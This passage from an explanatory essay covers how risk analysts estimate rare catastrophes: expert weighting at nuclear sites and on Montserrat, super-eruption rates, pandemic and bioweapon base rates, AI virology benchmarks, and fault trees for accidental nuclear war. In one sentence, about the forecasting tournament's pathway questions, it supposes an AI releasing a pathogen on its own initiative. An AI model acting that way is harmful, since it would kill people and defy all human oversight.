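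In the example with five experts, this change reduces the overall mean from 22 to 3.7 in 100,000, because the fifth expert's weight falls to 1% and the other four have a mean of 2.75. But the result depends on the size of the community. The committee also imagines a community slightly less than twice as large as the panel, which for a panel of five means nine people. The outlier's weight would then be one ninth, and the mean would be about 14. Two integrators who defined the scientific community differently could therefore produce estimates for the same power plant that differ nearly fourfold.

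The method also treats high and low outliers differently. Budnitz and colleagues advise against spending effort on an outlier whose estimate is lower than average, since it hardly affects the mean. They are right, and this saves time, but in practice it means that integrators will mostly reduce the weight of people who think the danger is greater than their colleagues do. The committee tries to prevent abuse by counting people as outliers only if they can't support their view with solid data or reasoning. However, the integrator and the rest of the panel judge that reasoning, and they already disagree with it.

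This is probably the best rule for handling an expert who is certain of something absurd. But a lone expert is sometimes right, and a method designed to represent the community's views will also reproduce its mistakes.

*Precision of Seismic Hazard Evaluations in Central and Eastern North America* (McGuire, 2012) uses the bootstrap to study how much a mean depends on who is on the panel. An analyst repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean each time. With the five experts in the example, about a third of the new panels would leave out the fifth expert. Those panels would all have a mean of 5 or less and the rest a mean above 20, a split few readers would guess from a published mean of 22.

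### From two models to one

Organisers soon gave the procedure a demanding test at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to store nuclear waste. They first used it to assess the risk of a volcanic eruption. For the earthquake hazard, six teams of three experts assessed the faults and seven individual experts assessed the ground motion. The organisers could remove an expert who promoted one model to the exclusion of all others. This rule is reasonable for evaluators, but it gives organisers some power over the result.

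Few sponsors can pay for so many people to study all the data and attend a series of workshops. SSHAC considered a panel unnecessary for most questions. It advised that a single integrator could handle even the hardest ones if the sponsor accepted less confidence in the result. The extra money spent on a panel mainly buys a more credible account of what specialists think, and it may not change the estimate.

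The old dispute over earthquake hazard in the eastern United States ended when the rivals built a model together. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* describes the four-year project by EPRI, the Department of Energy and the NRC. Their model of earthquake sources replaced the ones that industry and government had used since the late 1980s, and the NRC asked plants to re-evaluate their risk with it. Two analysts studying the same plant will now tend to get similar answers, largely because they start from the same inputs.

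### An eruption on Montserrat

A committee can spend four years on an earthquake model, but scientists may have only days to assess a volcano. In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began to throw out steam and ash after about 400 quiet years. Curry (2015) quotes the risk scientist Willy Aspinall's account of the debate that followed, in which some scientists feared a deadly explosion and others expected something more benign. The authorities had to decide whether to move the people who lived close to the volcano.

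In 1976, the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated people from around a restless volcano while scientists argued in public. The major eruption that some of them feared never came. According to lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, the criticism and recriminations that followed were the reason for using a formal procedure on nearby Montserrat.

The procedure was the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for the European Space Agency. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call it a key part of decision-making throughout the long eruption. According to *Risk assessment case history*, scientists on the island used it to estimate the probabilities of different events, typically over the following 12 months. They then used these probabilities to simulate the danger to individuals and to the whole population.

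Like SSHAC, Aspinall dislikes forced agreement. Resources for the Future's *The Cooke Method* (2010) reports his view that pressing experts for a consensus can be counterproductive and that advisers should measure the uncertainty instead. However, he doesn't assume that every expert deserves the same weight.

### How the classical model scores experts

The organiser first asks the experts seed questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. A volcanologist, for example, might have to estimate how long a little-known eruption lasted. For each question she gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, which she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being above the true value.

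If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall below her low number, 45% between the low and middle ones, 45% between the middle and high ones, and 5% above the high one. Call these expected shares p and the shares that actually occur s. The mismatch between them is

I = Σ s · ln(s/p),

which is zero if they are identical. With N seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large through bad luck. The organiser finds it by comparing 2N·I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

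An expert can be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the method also uses an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. It uses the same formula, but replaces s with the probabilities the expert assigned to the four bands (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) and p with the shares of the plausible scale that the bands cover. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. The organiser can also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight.

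Suppose Experts D and E answer 20 seed questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. D gives wide ranges and E gives narrow ones.

| | Expert D | Expert E |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bands | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.006 |
| Typical low, middle and high numbers | 30, 50, 70 | 45, 50, 55 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Product of the scores | 0.54 | 0.011 |
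| Share of the weight | 98% | 2% |

E's ranges are more informative, but the true value fell outside them eight times, while a calibrated expert would expect about two misses. The calibration score penalizes this so heavily that E has almost no influence.

Now suppose that D gives a 10% chance of a major explosion in the next year and E gives 40%. The simple average is 25%, but the weighted average is 10.6%. The governor has a single number and a defensible reason for it. But the weighting only sets how much each expert's estimate counts, and D and E still disagree as much as before.

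A year after the experts make their forecasts, the volcano's activity is some evidence of who was right. Montserrat is therefore a more favourable case than most catastrophes, because the experts can learn from the events that test their forecasts.

### Does weighting improve the answer?

Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation* reports that in 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. SSHAC permits equal weights when experts are equally informed and equally credible. Because most experts in those applications failed the calibration test while some passed, an organiser shouldn't assume equal credibility without testing for it.

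The case for Cooke's particular weights is less certain. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, find that performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of those 33 studies. But this comparison used the same seed questions to set and test the weights. Experts who were lucky on those questions received more weight, and the same lucky answers then counted in the test, which likely biased the result in the method's favour.

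Researchers can rarely test the weights on the questions the experts were hired to answer, because nobody learns the answers to most of them. Instead they use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Ten seed questions can be divided into eight for setting the weights and two for testing in 45 different ways, and researchers average the results. Two questions provide very little evidence of accuracy, but using more for testing leaves fewer for telling good experts from bad ones.

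Cooke (2013) reports in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that several researchers have tried this with his database since 2008. Not all their results agree, and he later discussed the discrepancies in part of *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. *Performance weights discussion aggregated expert judgments* describes the value of such weights as still disputed. The evidence supports preferring tested experts to untested ones, but it doesn't show that this formula gives the best weights.

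The formula is sensitive to choices that have little to do with expertise. If E had answered ten seed questions instead of 20 and missed the same share, the calibration score would have been 0.10 rather than 0.006, because a shorter run of misses is easier to attribute to chance. Flandoli, Giorgi and colleagues (2009), in *Metrics for expert judgement in volcanic hazard assessment*, compare Cooke's scores with a method that uses the likelihood of each expert's performance. Aspinall was one of the colleagues, so even an experienced user of the classical model was interested in alternatives.

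Seed questions also have to resemble the real question. *Weighing Scientists* quotes Aspinall on a 2003 study of thousands of small, old earth dams in Britain. After a group discussion, he asked each expert separately how long a particular type of dam would take to fail once it began to leak internally. Questions about documented dam failures would closely resemble this task. Good seed questions are much harder to write for a catastrophe with no precedent, and in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate with their estimates of long-run risk. Weighting experts by their answers to such questions would produce a single estimate of AI risk, but there is little reason to expect that estimate to be better.

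### When the record itself changes

Experts can also change their estimates because someone has reanalysed the existing record. A super-eruption throws out at least 1,000 billion tonnes of material. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues estimate in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (2018) that one happens every 17,000 years on average. They describe this interval as substantially shorter than previous estimates, although no super-eruption had happened since those estimates were made.

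Most of the change came from how they treated flaws in the database. Old eruptions are easy to miss because erosion, later eruptions and the sea can hide their deposits. If geologists know of two super-eruptions in 100,000 years, the simplest estimate is one every 50,000 years. If they have probably missed as many as they have found, the estimate becomes one every 25,000. Rounding is also a problem, because an eruption listed at magnitude 8.0 may really have been a 7.96, just too small to count as a super-eruption.

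The researchers used only the last 100,000 years of the record. The Inquirer's *Volcanic 'super-eruptions' more frequent than thought* explains that geologists are more likely to have found nearly all the large eruptions in that period. A longer record would contain more events but also more gaps, so researchers have to decide how far back to go. The hydrologists with the dammed river faced a similar choice.

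Other analyses reach differing results. Sheldrake and Caricchi, in *Regional variability in the frequency and magnitude of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, also correct for eruptions missing from the record, but their rates for large eruptions since the last ice age are similar to earlier estimates. *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions* reports a relationship between size and frequency that holds up to magnitude 7. Extended beyond magnitude 8, the relationship predicts a maximum size much smaller than eruptions known to have happened. The paper attributes this to a different mechanism in the largest eruptions. If so, data on thousands of smaller eruptions may be little help in estimating how often super-eruptions occur.

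The estimate of 17,000 years is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years. There has been no super-eruption in the last 20,000 years, but that does little to narrow this range. If the average time between super-eruptions is 17,000 years and they occur at random, there is a 31% chance of a gap that long. Rougier said in a statement quoted by ZME Science (2017) that we have been "slightly lucky", but that the gap does not mean an eruption is overdue.

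If super-eruptions happen once every 17,000 years on average, the chance of one between the 2022 tournament and 2100 is about 0.46%. The tournament's superforecasters gave only a 0.05% chance to all natural catastrophes that would kill a tenth of humanity. The two figures are consistent only if no more than about one super-eruption in nine would be that deadly. That is possible, since our species survived the super-eruption of Toba in Indonesia, one of the largest known, about 75,000 years ago. But no scientist has observed a super-eruption, and counting past ones more accurately would not show how many people the next one would kill.

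## Natural and engineered pandemics: the same forecasters with and without a base rate

People have recorded deadly epidemics for centuries, but nobody has shown that a genetically engineered pathogen caused any of them. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast both natural and engineered pandemics, with the same thresholds and deadlines. If a base rate increases agreement, the experts and superforecasters should have agreed more about natural pathogens than about engineered ones. This is close to a controlled comparison, but the risk from engineered pathogens also depends on human intentions, which are hard to forecast with or without a historical record.

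### Counting past epidemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) assembles a worldwide record of large epidemics over four centuries. It lists 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. It gives a death toll for 182 of them, records only that another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and has no death toll for the remaining 105. *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, from Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore, explains that the researchers used outbreaks with no known medical intervention.

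Epidemics from different centuries can be compared by their intensity, which is the number of deaths divided by the world population and by the epidemic's duration. An epidemic that kills 1% of humanity over two years has an intensity of 0.5% a year. The annual probability of an extreme epidemic is then roughly the number of new epidemics a year multiplied by the share of epidemics that are at least that intense.

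Very intense epidemics are too rare to count directly, so the researchers estimate the share from a curve fitted to all the intensities. They use a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an epidemic's intensity exceeds x is

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and a larger ξ makes the probability fall more slowly. Suppose ξ is 1 and 10% of epidemics exceed some intensity. About 5% then exceed twice that intensity, and about 1% exceed ten times it. If the probability fell exponentially instead, 1% would exceed twice the intensity and only one in ten billion would exceed ten times it. The choice of curve hardly matters for ordinary epidemics but almost completely determines the estimate for the worst ones.

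Duke-NUS reports a 2% chance each year of a pandemic as severe as COVID-19. Someone born in 2000 had about a 38% chance of living through one by 2021, which surprised the researchers.

In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues put the probability of a repeat of the 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic in the record, at between 0.27% and 1.75% a year. The range is wide because new epidemics have started much more often in some periods than in others. Over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, the lower rate implies a 19% chance of a repeat and the higher rate 75%. Marani and colleagues also estimate that the yearly probability of an extreme epidemic could rise up to threefold in the coming decades, because diseases may pass from animals to humans more often as people disturb more wildlife habitats.

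### How forecasters adjusted the record

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Bridget Williams with FRI, reports that the teams' base rates usually ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% a year. The most common were 0.3% to 0.35%, which several teams converted into a 20 to 24% chance by 2100. The full range implies a 7.5% to 32% chance by 2100.

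The teams disagreed about which period to use and how much to trust death tolls from many centuries ago. If the 1918 influenza is the only epidemic that qualifies, counting from 1900 gives a rate of 0.8% a year, and counting from 1700 gives 0.3%. This base rate is one of the best available for any catastrophe, but it still depends on the choice of reference class.

Both groups then lowered the usual figure. The experts' median was 8.14%, between a third and two-fifths of that figure, and the superforecasters' was 3.63%, less than a fifth of it. Participants cited vaccines, antibiotics, disease surveillance and better general health as reasons for a lower estimate. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no immunity to a disease that was already common elsewhere, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that this can hardly happen now that the world is so connected.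 Participants also cited reasons for a higher estimate, including faster travel, ageing populations, climate change and new patterns of land use. According to Williams, the teams often listed such considerations without judging how they balanced out.

The historical record is little help in estimating the size of the reduction. No epidemic since 1920 has killed 1% of humanity within five years, but even at a constant rate of 0.33% a year, there would be a 71% chance of a century without one. The record therefore doesn't prove that modern medicine has lowered the risk, and it is compatible with either group's reduction or with none.

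The experts also expected the risk to change over time in a way that could not be inferred from any historical average. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* converts their forecasts into annual rates.

| Experts' annual risk of a pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity | Before 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |
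| Engineered pathogen | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses these rates to test the idea that humanity is entering an especially dangerous period. Engineered risk nearly doubles after 2030, which is consistent with that idea, but natural risk also rises by half and then falls to a third of its peak. The experts seem to have expected risk to follow much the same course over the coming century for both kinds of pathogen, although they had a base rate only for natural ones. With just 14 biosecurity experts, the pattern could also partly reflect who happened to answer.

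### A base rate of zero

For most questions about biological weapons, participants who counted only events that met the question's criteria got a base rate of zero. The main exception was the question about a state killing at least 1,000 people with a biological weapon, which Japan did in China during the Second World War. Other participants wanted to include attempted or suspected attacks, or cases where someone would have used a weapon if they could have obtained one.

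Some participants also counted the siege of Caffa in 1346, when attackers reportedly threw plague victims' bodies into the city. A few writers have suggested that this brought the Black Death to Europe, which would mean that biological warfare had already killed many millions of people. Several historians think the siege was probably unimportant. Forecasters who count Caffa as a mass-casualty attack get a base rate of 0.15% a year (one event in 676 years) rather than zero.

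Laboratory accidents raise a similar problem because scientists cannot always tell where a pathogen came from, as with COVID-19. FRI planned to ask a panel of experts how likely it was that each deadly outbreak had escaped from a laboratory. If the panel answered 30%, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event. A forecaster who gives COVID-19 a 30% chance of a laboratory origin and sees no other candidates in the past 80 years has a base rate of about 0.4% a year, while one who also sees no other candidates but is sure COVID-19 came directly from animals has a base rate of zero.

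Even people who agree that the count is zero may disagree about why. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that the near-total absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation". The technical barriers seem low and deterrence seems weak, so attackers may prefer other weapons, or the taboo against biological weapons may be stronger than people assume.

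The explanation matters because it determines whether attacks are likely to stay rare. If they have been rare because few people had the skill, technology that spreads the skill makes the past a poor guide to the future, but if hardly anyone wants to use a weapon that cannot be aimed, better technology changes much less. Most of the tournament's teams expected dangerous pathogens to become easier to make, though many participants doubted that a state or terrorist group would choose one over bombs or bullets. Others thought that a state without nuclear weapons might want a pathogen as a deterrent, or that a group might want to kill everyone. The historical record is consistent with all of these views.

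### The gap grows with the death toll

The table compares the two groups' medians for 2100. The ratio is the larger median divided by the smaller.

| Event by 2100 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% | 8.14% | 3.63% | 2.2 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Natural pathogen kills over 10% | 0.85% | 1% | 1.2 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 10% | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
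| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

For pandemics that kill over 1% of humanity, the experts and superforecasters disagreed about as much on natural pathogens as on engineered ones. That counts against the simple thesis, because having a base rate appears to have made almost no difference to their disagreement. Perhaps both groups started from their forecast for natural pandemics and adjusted it slightly for engineered ones, which would explain why each group's two medians are so similar.

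The evidence supports the thesis much more strongly for the more severe outcomes. The groups gave similar estimates for a natural catastrophe, but their estimates for an engineered one differed by a factor of almost four. The natural catastrophe was also an unusual case in which the superforecasters were slightly more worried. For extinction, the estimates differed by a factor of 5.6 for natural pathogens and 100 for engineered ones.

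Most of the hundredfold gap concerns what would happen after a catastrophe began. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought it was that an engineered catastrophe would end in extinction. The result is about 1 in 3 for the experts and 1 in 80 for the superforecasters, a 27-fold difference. The remaining factor of 3.75 concerns whether the catastrophe would happen at all. (Nobody gave these conditional probabilities directly, and a ratio of two medians need not match any one person's view.)

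No epidemic in the 400-year record came anywhere near killing most of humanity, so using historical data to estimate the chance of one that would requires trusting the fitted curve. In their conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that such a pandemic now occurs on average at least once every 12,000 years, even if vaccines start to arrive within a year. Taken literally, that is a chance of 0.65% or more by 2100. Both groups in the tournament gave only about 1% to a natural pandemic that kills just a tenth of humanity.

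For natural and engineered pathogens together, the median forecast for extinction was 1.01% among the experts and 0.012% among the superforecasters, an 84-fold gap. These figures need more caution than the over-1% forecasts because they come from surveys outside the main tournament, in which participants did not write down their reasoning. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so replacing one or two of the experts could have changed it a lot.

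The experts were also unusual. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students, and FRI had recruited some participants through organisations that work on existential risk. Williams and her colleagues told a reader that they would expect the group to be more worried than people who attend a global health security conference. A more typical sample of biosecurity specialists might have given forecasts closer to the superforecasters', but nobody has asked such a sample the same questions.

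Between the surveys before and after the tournament, both groups' median estimates of the risk of extinction from natural pathogens, for which there is a historical record, fell by about a factor of ten. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median fell by a similar factor while the experts' rose slightly, so the gap between the groups widened roughly tenfold during four months of discussion. Many experts dropped out, but this doesn't explain the changes, because Williams found the same ones among people who completed both surveys.

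### Similar pathways, different totals

If experts think engineered pandemics are much more dangerous than superforecasters do, they should also expect more events that could lead to one. The tournament asked how many such events would occur by 2050.

| Expected number of events by 2050 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escapes that kill over 1,000 people | 0.5 | 0.68 |
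| Biological attacks that kill over 1,000 people | 3.4 | 2 |
| Biological attacks that kill over 100,000 people | 0 | 0.19 |

The figures for attacks are the sum of the medians for states and for other groups. The experts expected more attacks than the superforecasters did but fewer laboratory escapes, and their median for attacks that kill over 100,000 people was zero. Yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, by the same date.

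Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular pathways. If so, the large gap between the groups' overall estimates partly reflects different general impressions, and a forecaster who compared their own overall and pathway estimates would have to revise at least one of them. She also suggests that the experts may have had other pathways in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own initiative, which might not count as an attack by a state or a group.

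There are also more mundane explanations. Most of the pathway questions were optional, so different experts may have answered different ones, and medians from different groups of people need not add up. Some experts may also have entered the most likely number of attacks instead of the average number. Someone who sees a 10% chance of one large attack should answer 0.1, but the most likely number is zero. The superforecasters, who are used to such questions, gave fractional answers.

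The groups' forecasts for laboratory escapes and smaller attacks differed less than twofold, so the pathway questions, like the tournament's short-run indicators, do little to help settle the disagreement.

### A capability that arrived early

The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), covered a smaller, nearer catastrophe and tied it to something measurable. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill over 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%.

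They then estimated the same risk assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. One level was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. On that assumption, the experts' median estimate rose fivefold to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers, so the two groups differed little even though the event has no agreed precedent.

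Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared the two and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

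A measurable capability can therefore usefully anchor forecasts of a hazard that has no historical record. Everybody could see that the condition had been met, and the experts had said in advance how much it would matter. By their own figures, the median expert's forecast should have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%, unless something else had changed, such as the safeguards in place. In a related scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to do dangerous laboratory work, the experts' median forecast was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

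There is little sign that estimates rose. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports an FRI survey of 77 people conducted after August 2025. The respondents' median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, under a slightly broader definition that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. These were different surveys, so the result does not show that the original experts failed to follow their own forecasts. Some respondents may not have known about o3's score. Others may have decided, once an AI had passed the test, that the test was less informative than it had seemed.

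Turning a test score into a risk estimate requires further assumptions about who would attack, how, and with what success. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out such assumptions in a model of attacks by lone individuals. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed it and gave median estimates similar to the author's, all with high uncertainty. Their agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because they reviewed the author's report rather than building their own models.

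### What novices could do in a laboratory

Parry and colleagues' survey concerned a more direct measurement, a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates the use of AI in biology. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. Of those with the internet alone, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI. If the groups were nearly equal in size, that is about five people in the first group and four in the second.

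Before seeing the results, the median forecaster predicted 12% and 27%. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest away, with 30% and 40%, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence against a success rate of 27% for novices with these models. It is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help, since four successes in about 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%.

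Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again. After learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the answers in the first survey ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread, and Parry and colleagues report substantially narrower ranges in the second.

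This is one of the few cases in which forecasters' estimates were directly observed to converge for a catastrophe without a clear precedent. However, the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the results, and either could have narrowed the range. A second group that saw only the other estimates would have shown how much of the change came from conformity.

The survey also recorded how forecasters expected to respond to future trials. If a trial with newer models found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecasts for the success rate of novices with AI were 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test and overestimated how soon it would help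 novices in a laboratory, so their past errors don't show whether these numbers are too high or too low.

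## Nuclear war: what a record without the event can show

Only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, and it last did so in August 1945. Analysts agree on this record, whereas forecasters of natural pandemics had to decide which death tolls to trust. But 81 years without a nuclear attack are consistent with annual probabilities that differ by a factor of hundreds, so analysts have looked for more information in false alarms, conventional wars and expert surveys.

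### Eighty-one quiet years

If each year counts as a trial, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/81, or 3.7%, on the annual probability of nuclear use after 81 years without it. Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate. It assumes a uniform prior, meaning that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. After k events in n trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is then (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no events in 81 years, the estimate is 1/83, or 1.2% for the next year. Under the same prior, the chance of at least one use in the 74 years to 2100 is 74/156, or 47%.

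An analyst who includes 1945 counts one event in 82 years and gets an estimate of 2/84, or 2.4%, about twice the estimate that excludes 1945. A colleague could object that only one country had the bomb in 1945, so nobody could retaliate.

The table shows how well different annual probabilities fit the record.

| Annual probability of nuclear use | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of use by 2100 |
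|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 7% |
| 1% | 44% | 52% |
| 2% | 19% | 78% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 94% |

Someone who started out thinking that the annual probability of nuclear use was equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should now favour the lower figure by only a little over 2 to 1. Yet nuclear use this century is very unlikely at 0.01% a year and slightly more likely than not at 1%.

### Years that are not alike

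Both rules treat 1962 like any other year. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban Missile Crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. If he was right and the risk in each of the other 80 years was 0.1%, the average was about 0.5% a year, but four-fifths of the total risk came from 1962. An analyst estimating next year's risk needs to know whether there will be a crisis, and the record of 81 years without nuclear war does not help predict that.

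Bunn also cites a 2022 estimate by US agencies that there was a 50% chance Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive stopped short of Crimea, so the fact that Russia didn't use them is not evidence against the estimate.

The weapons and the treaties have changed too. Albertson, Amato and colleagues point to China's growing arsenal, the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan, and the expiry in February 2026 of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, in *Strategy for a new nuclear age*. Someone who thinks a new era began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has only four complete years of data. Laplace's rule then gives an annual probability of 1/6, or about 17%, which hardly anyone believes. With such a short record, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

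### A record that needs survivors

A war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so people will always look back on a history without one. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* states the general objection that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies this objection to disasters such as the asteroid impact 65 million years ago and defines a measure of the overconfidence that comes from ignoring it.

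If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 5% chance of human extinction every year, about 16 would still have people after 81 years. If the annual risk were 0.1%, about 922 would. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet would have the same record, with no extinction in it. Philosophers disagree about whether a historian can treat her own existence as evidence that her planet is one of the safer ones.

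The objection is much weaker for nuclear war in general, because most nuclear wars would leave many survivors. Suppose a dangerous world has a 50% chance of having had a war by now, and that the war would have killed half of humanity. Among 100 such worlds, the 50 peaceful ones contain two-thirds of the people still alive. Seeing no war favours a perfectly safe world over a dangerous one by 1.5 to 1, instead of 2 to 1 without the correction for survivorship. For an attack on one city, the correction would be negligible. The lack of any nuclear attack since 1945 is therefore real evidence about the risk of attacks, though much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

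### Building the probability from false alarms

A fault tree breaks a disaster that has never happened into steps, some of which have happened. Hellman notes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers already use this kind of analysis for nuclear power and spaceflight, but that it is hard to transfer to nuclear deterrence.

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a fault tree for a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches in response. In the American system, operators hold a first-level conference when one type of sensor gives a warning, and a second-level conference if another type of sensor confirms it. If they then have high confidence in the threat, they brief the president, who decides whether to launch. From 1977 to 1983 there were between 43 and 255 first-level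 conferences a year, and either none or two second-level conferences. No American alarm is known to have reached the president.

The model adds the rates of alternative causes and multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all happen. A simplified version for periods of low tension has three steps:

1. The two countries together have about 1.7 second-level alarms a year, assuming that Russia's rate matches the American one. That makes about 63 from 1975 to 2012.
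2. If none of the 63 reached a national leader, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 65 chance that the next one will.
3. One alarm is known to have reached a leader, who did not launch. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 3 chance of a launch next time.

Multiplying these gives about 0.9% a year. (The alarm in step 3 happened in Russia in 1995. Counting it in step 2 as well would double the result.)

The full model also includes crises and nuclear terrorism. Its mean estimate is 2% a year and its median is 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean falls to 1%, the median to 0.3%, and the bottom of the range to 0.001%. Specialists disagree about whether leaders would ever believe such an alarm, and no public data settle the question.

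The counts of false alarms affect these results less than they seem to. In the simplified version, halving the number of alarms lowers the product of the first two steps only from 2.6% to 2.5%, because fewer alarms also mean less evidence that operators catch them. Barrett and colleagues find a milder form of this effect in their model. The product is close to 1/37, and an analyst who knew nothing about sensors would get roughly the same figure from 37 years without a nuclear war.

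The risk estimate also depends on assumptions about crises. In the model, the two countries spend an average of about 14 hours a year in a crisis, yet those hours account for around half of the mean risk. The most likely crisis rate, one in 50 years, is based on the Cuban Missile Crisis alone. The alarm data were already three decades old in 2013, because the US military had stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s.

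Hellman had earlier estimated a risk of about 1% a year from all causes. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from him, so their similar result is not independent confirmation. They advise readers to put less weight on particular values than on ranges and trends. The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year.

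### Luck or working safeguards

The 1995 alarm began when Russia's warning system detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible Trident missile from an American submarine. Russia's leaders considered an immediate nuclear response and decided against it. GCRI's *New Paper*, which announced the fault-tree study by the institute's researchers, gives the incident as an example of war having "come close to happening". But in the fault tree, the same incident is a case in which a leader received a false alarm and made the right decision. Someone who trusts the safeguards can say they worked, since the alarm was serious and nobody launched.

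Suppose one analyst thinks an alarm like the one in 1995 has a 50% chance of causing a launch, and another thinks 0.1%. The absence of a launch in 1995 favours the second analyst by only 2 to 1. Ten similar alarms without a launch would favour her by about 1,000 to 1, but only if both analysts agreed that the ten were equally dangerous. The first analyst could reply that most were trivial and that the world was lucky in the two or three that mattered.

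Counting more near misses does not settle this, because each one is both another chance for war to start and another occasion when it did not. Laplace's rule gives an annual risk of 1.0% for ten near misses in 81 years without war, and 1.2% for forty.

Governments also keep many incidents secret. When a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs, a Defense Department spokesman described them as unarmed and incapable of exploding. Common Dreams' *More We Learn About Nuclear Past, More Accident Seems Likely* (2014) contrasts this with documents declassified in 2013, which showed how much had depended on just one of four safety mechanisms. The list of near misses available to analysts was therefore different in 2014 than in 2000.

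### How often large wars happen

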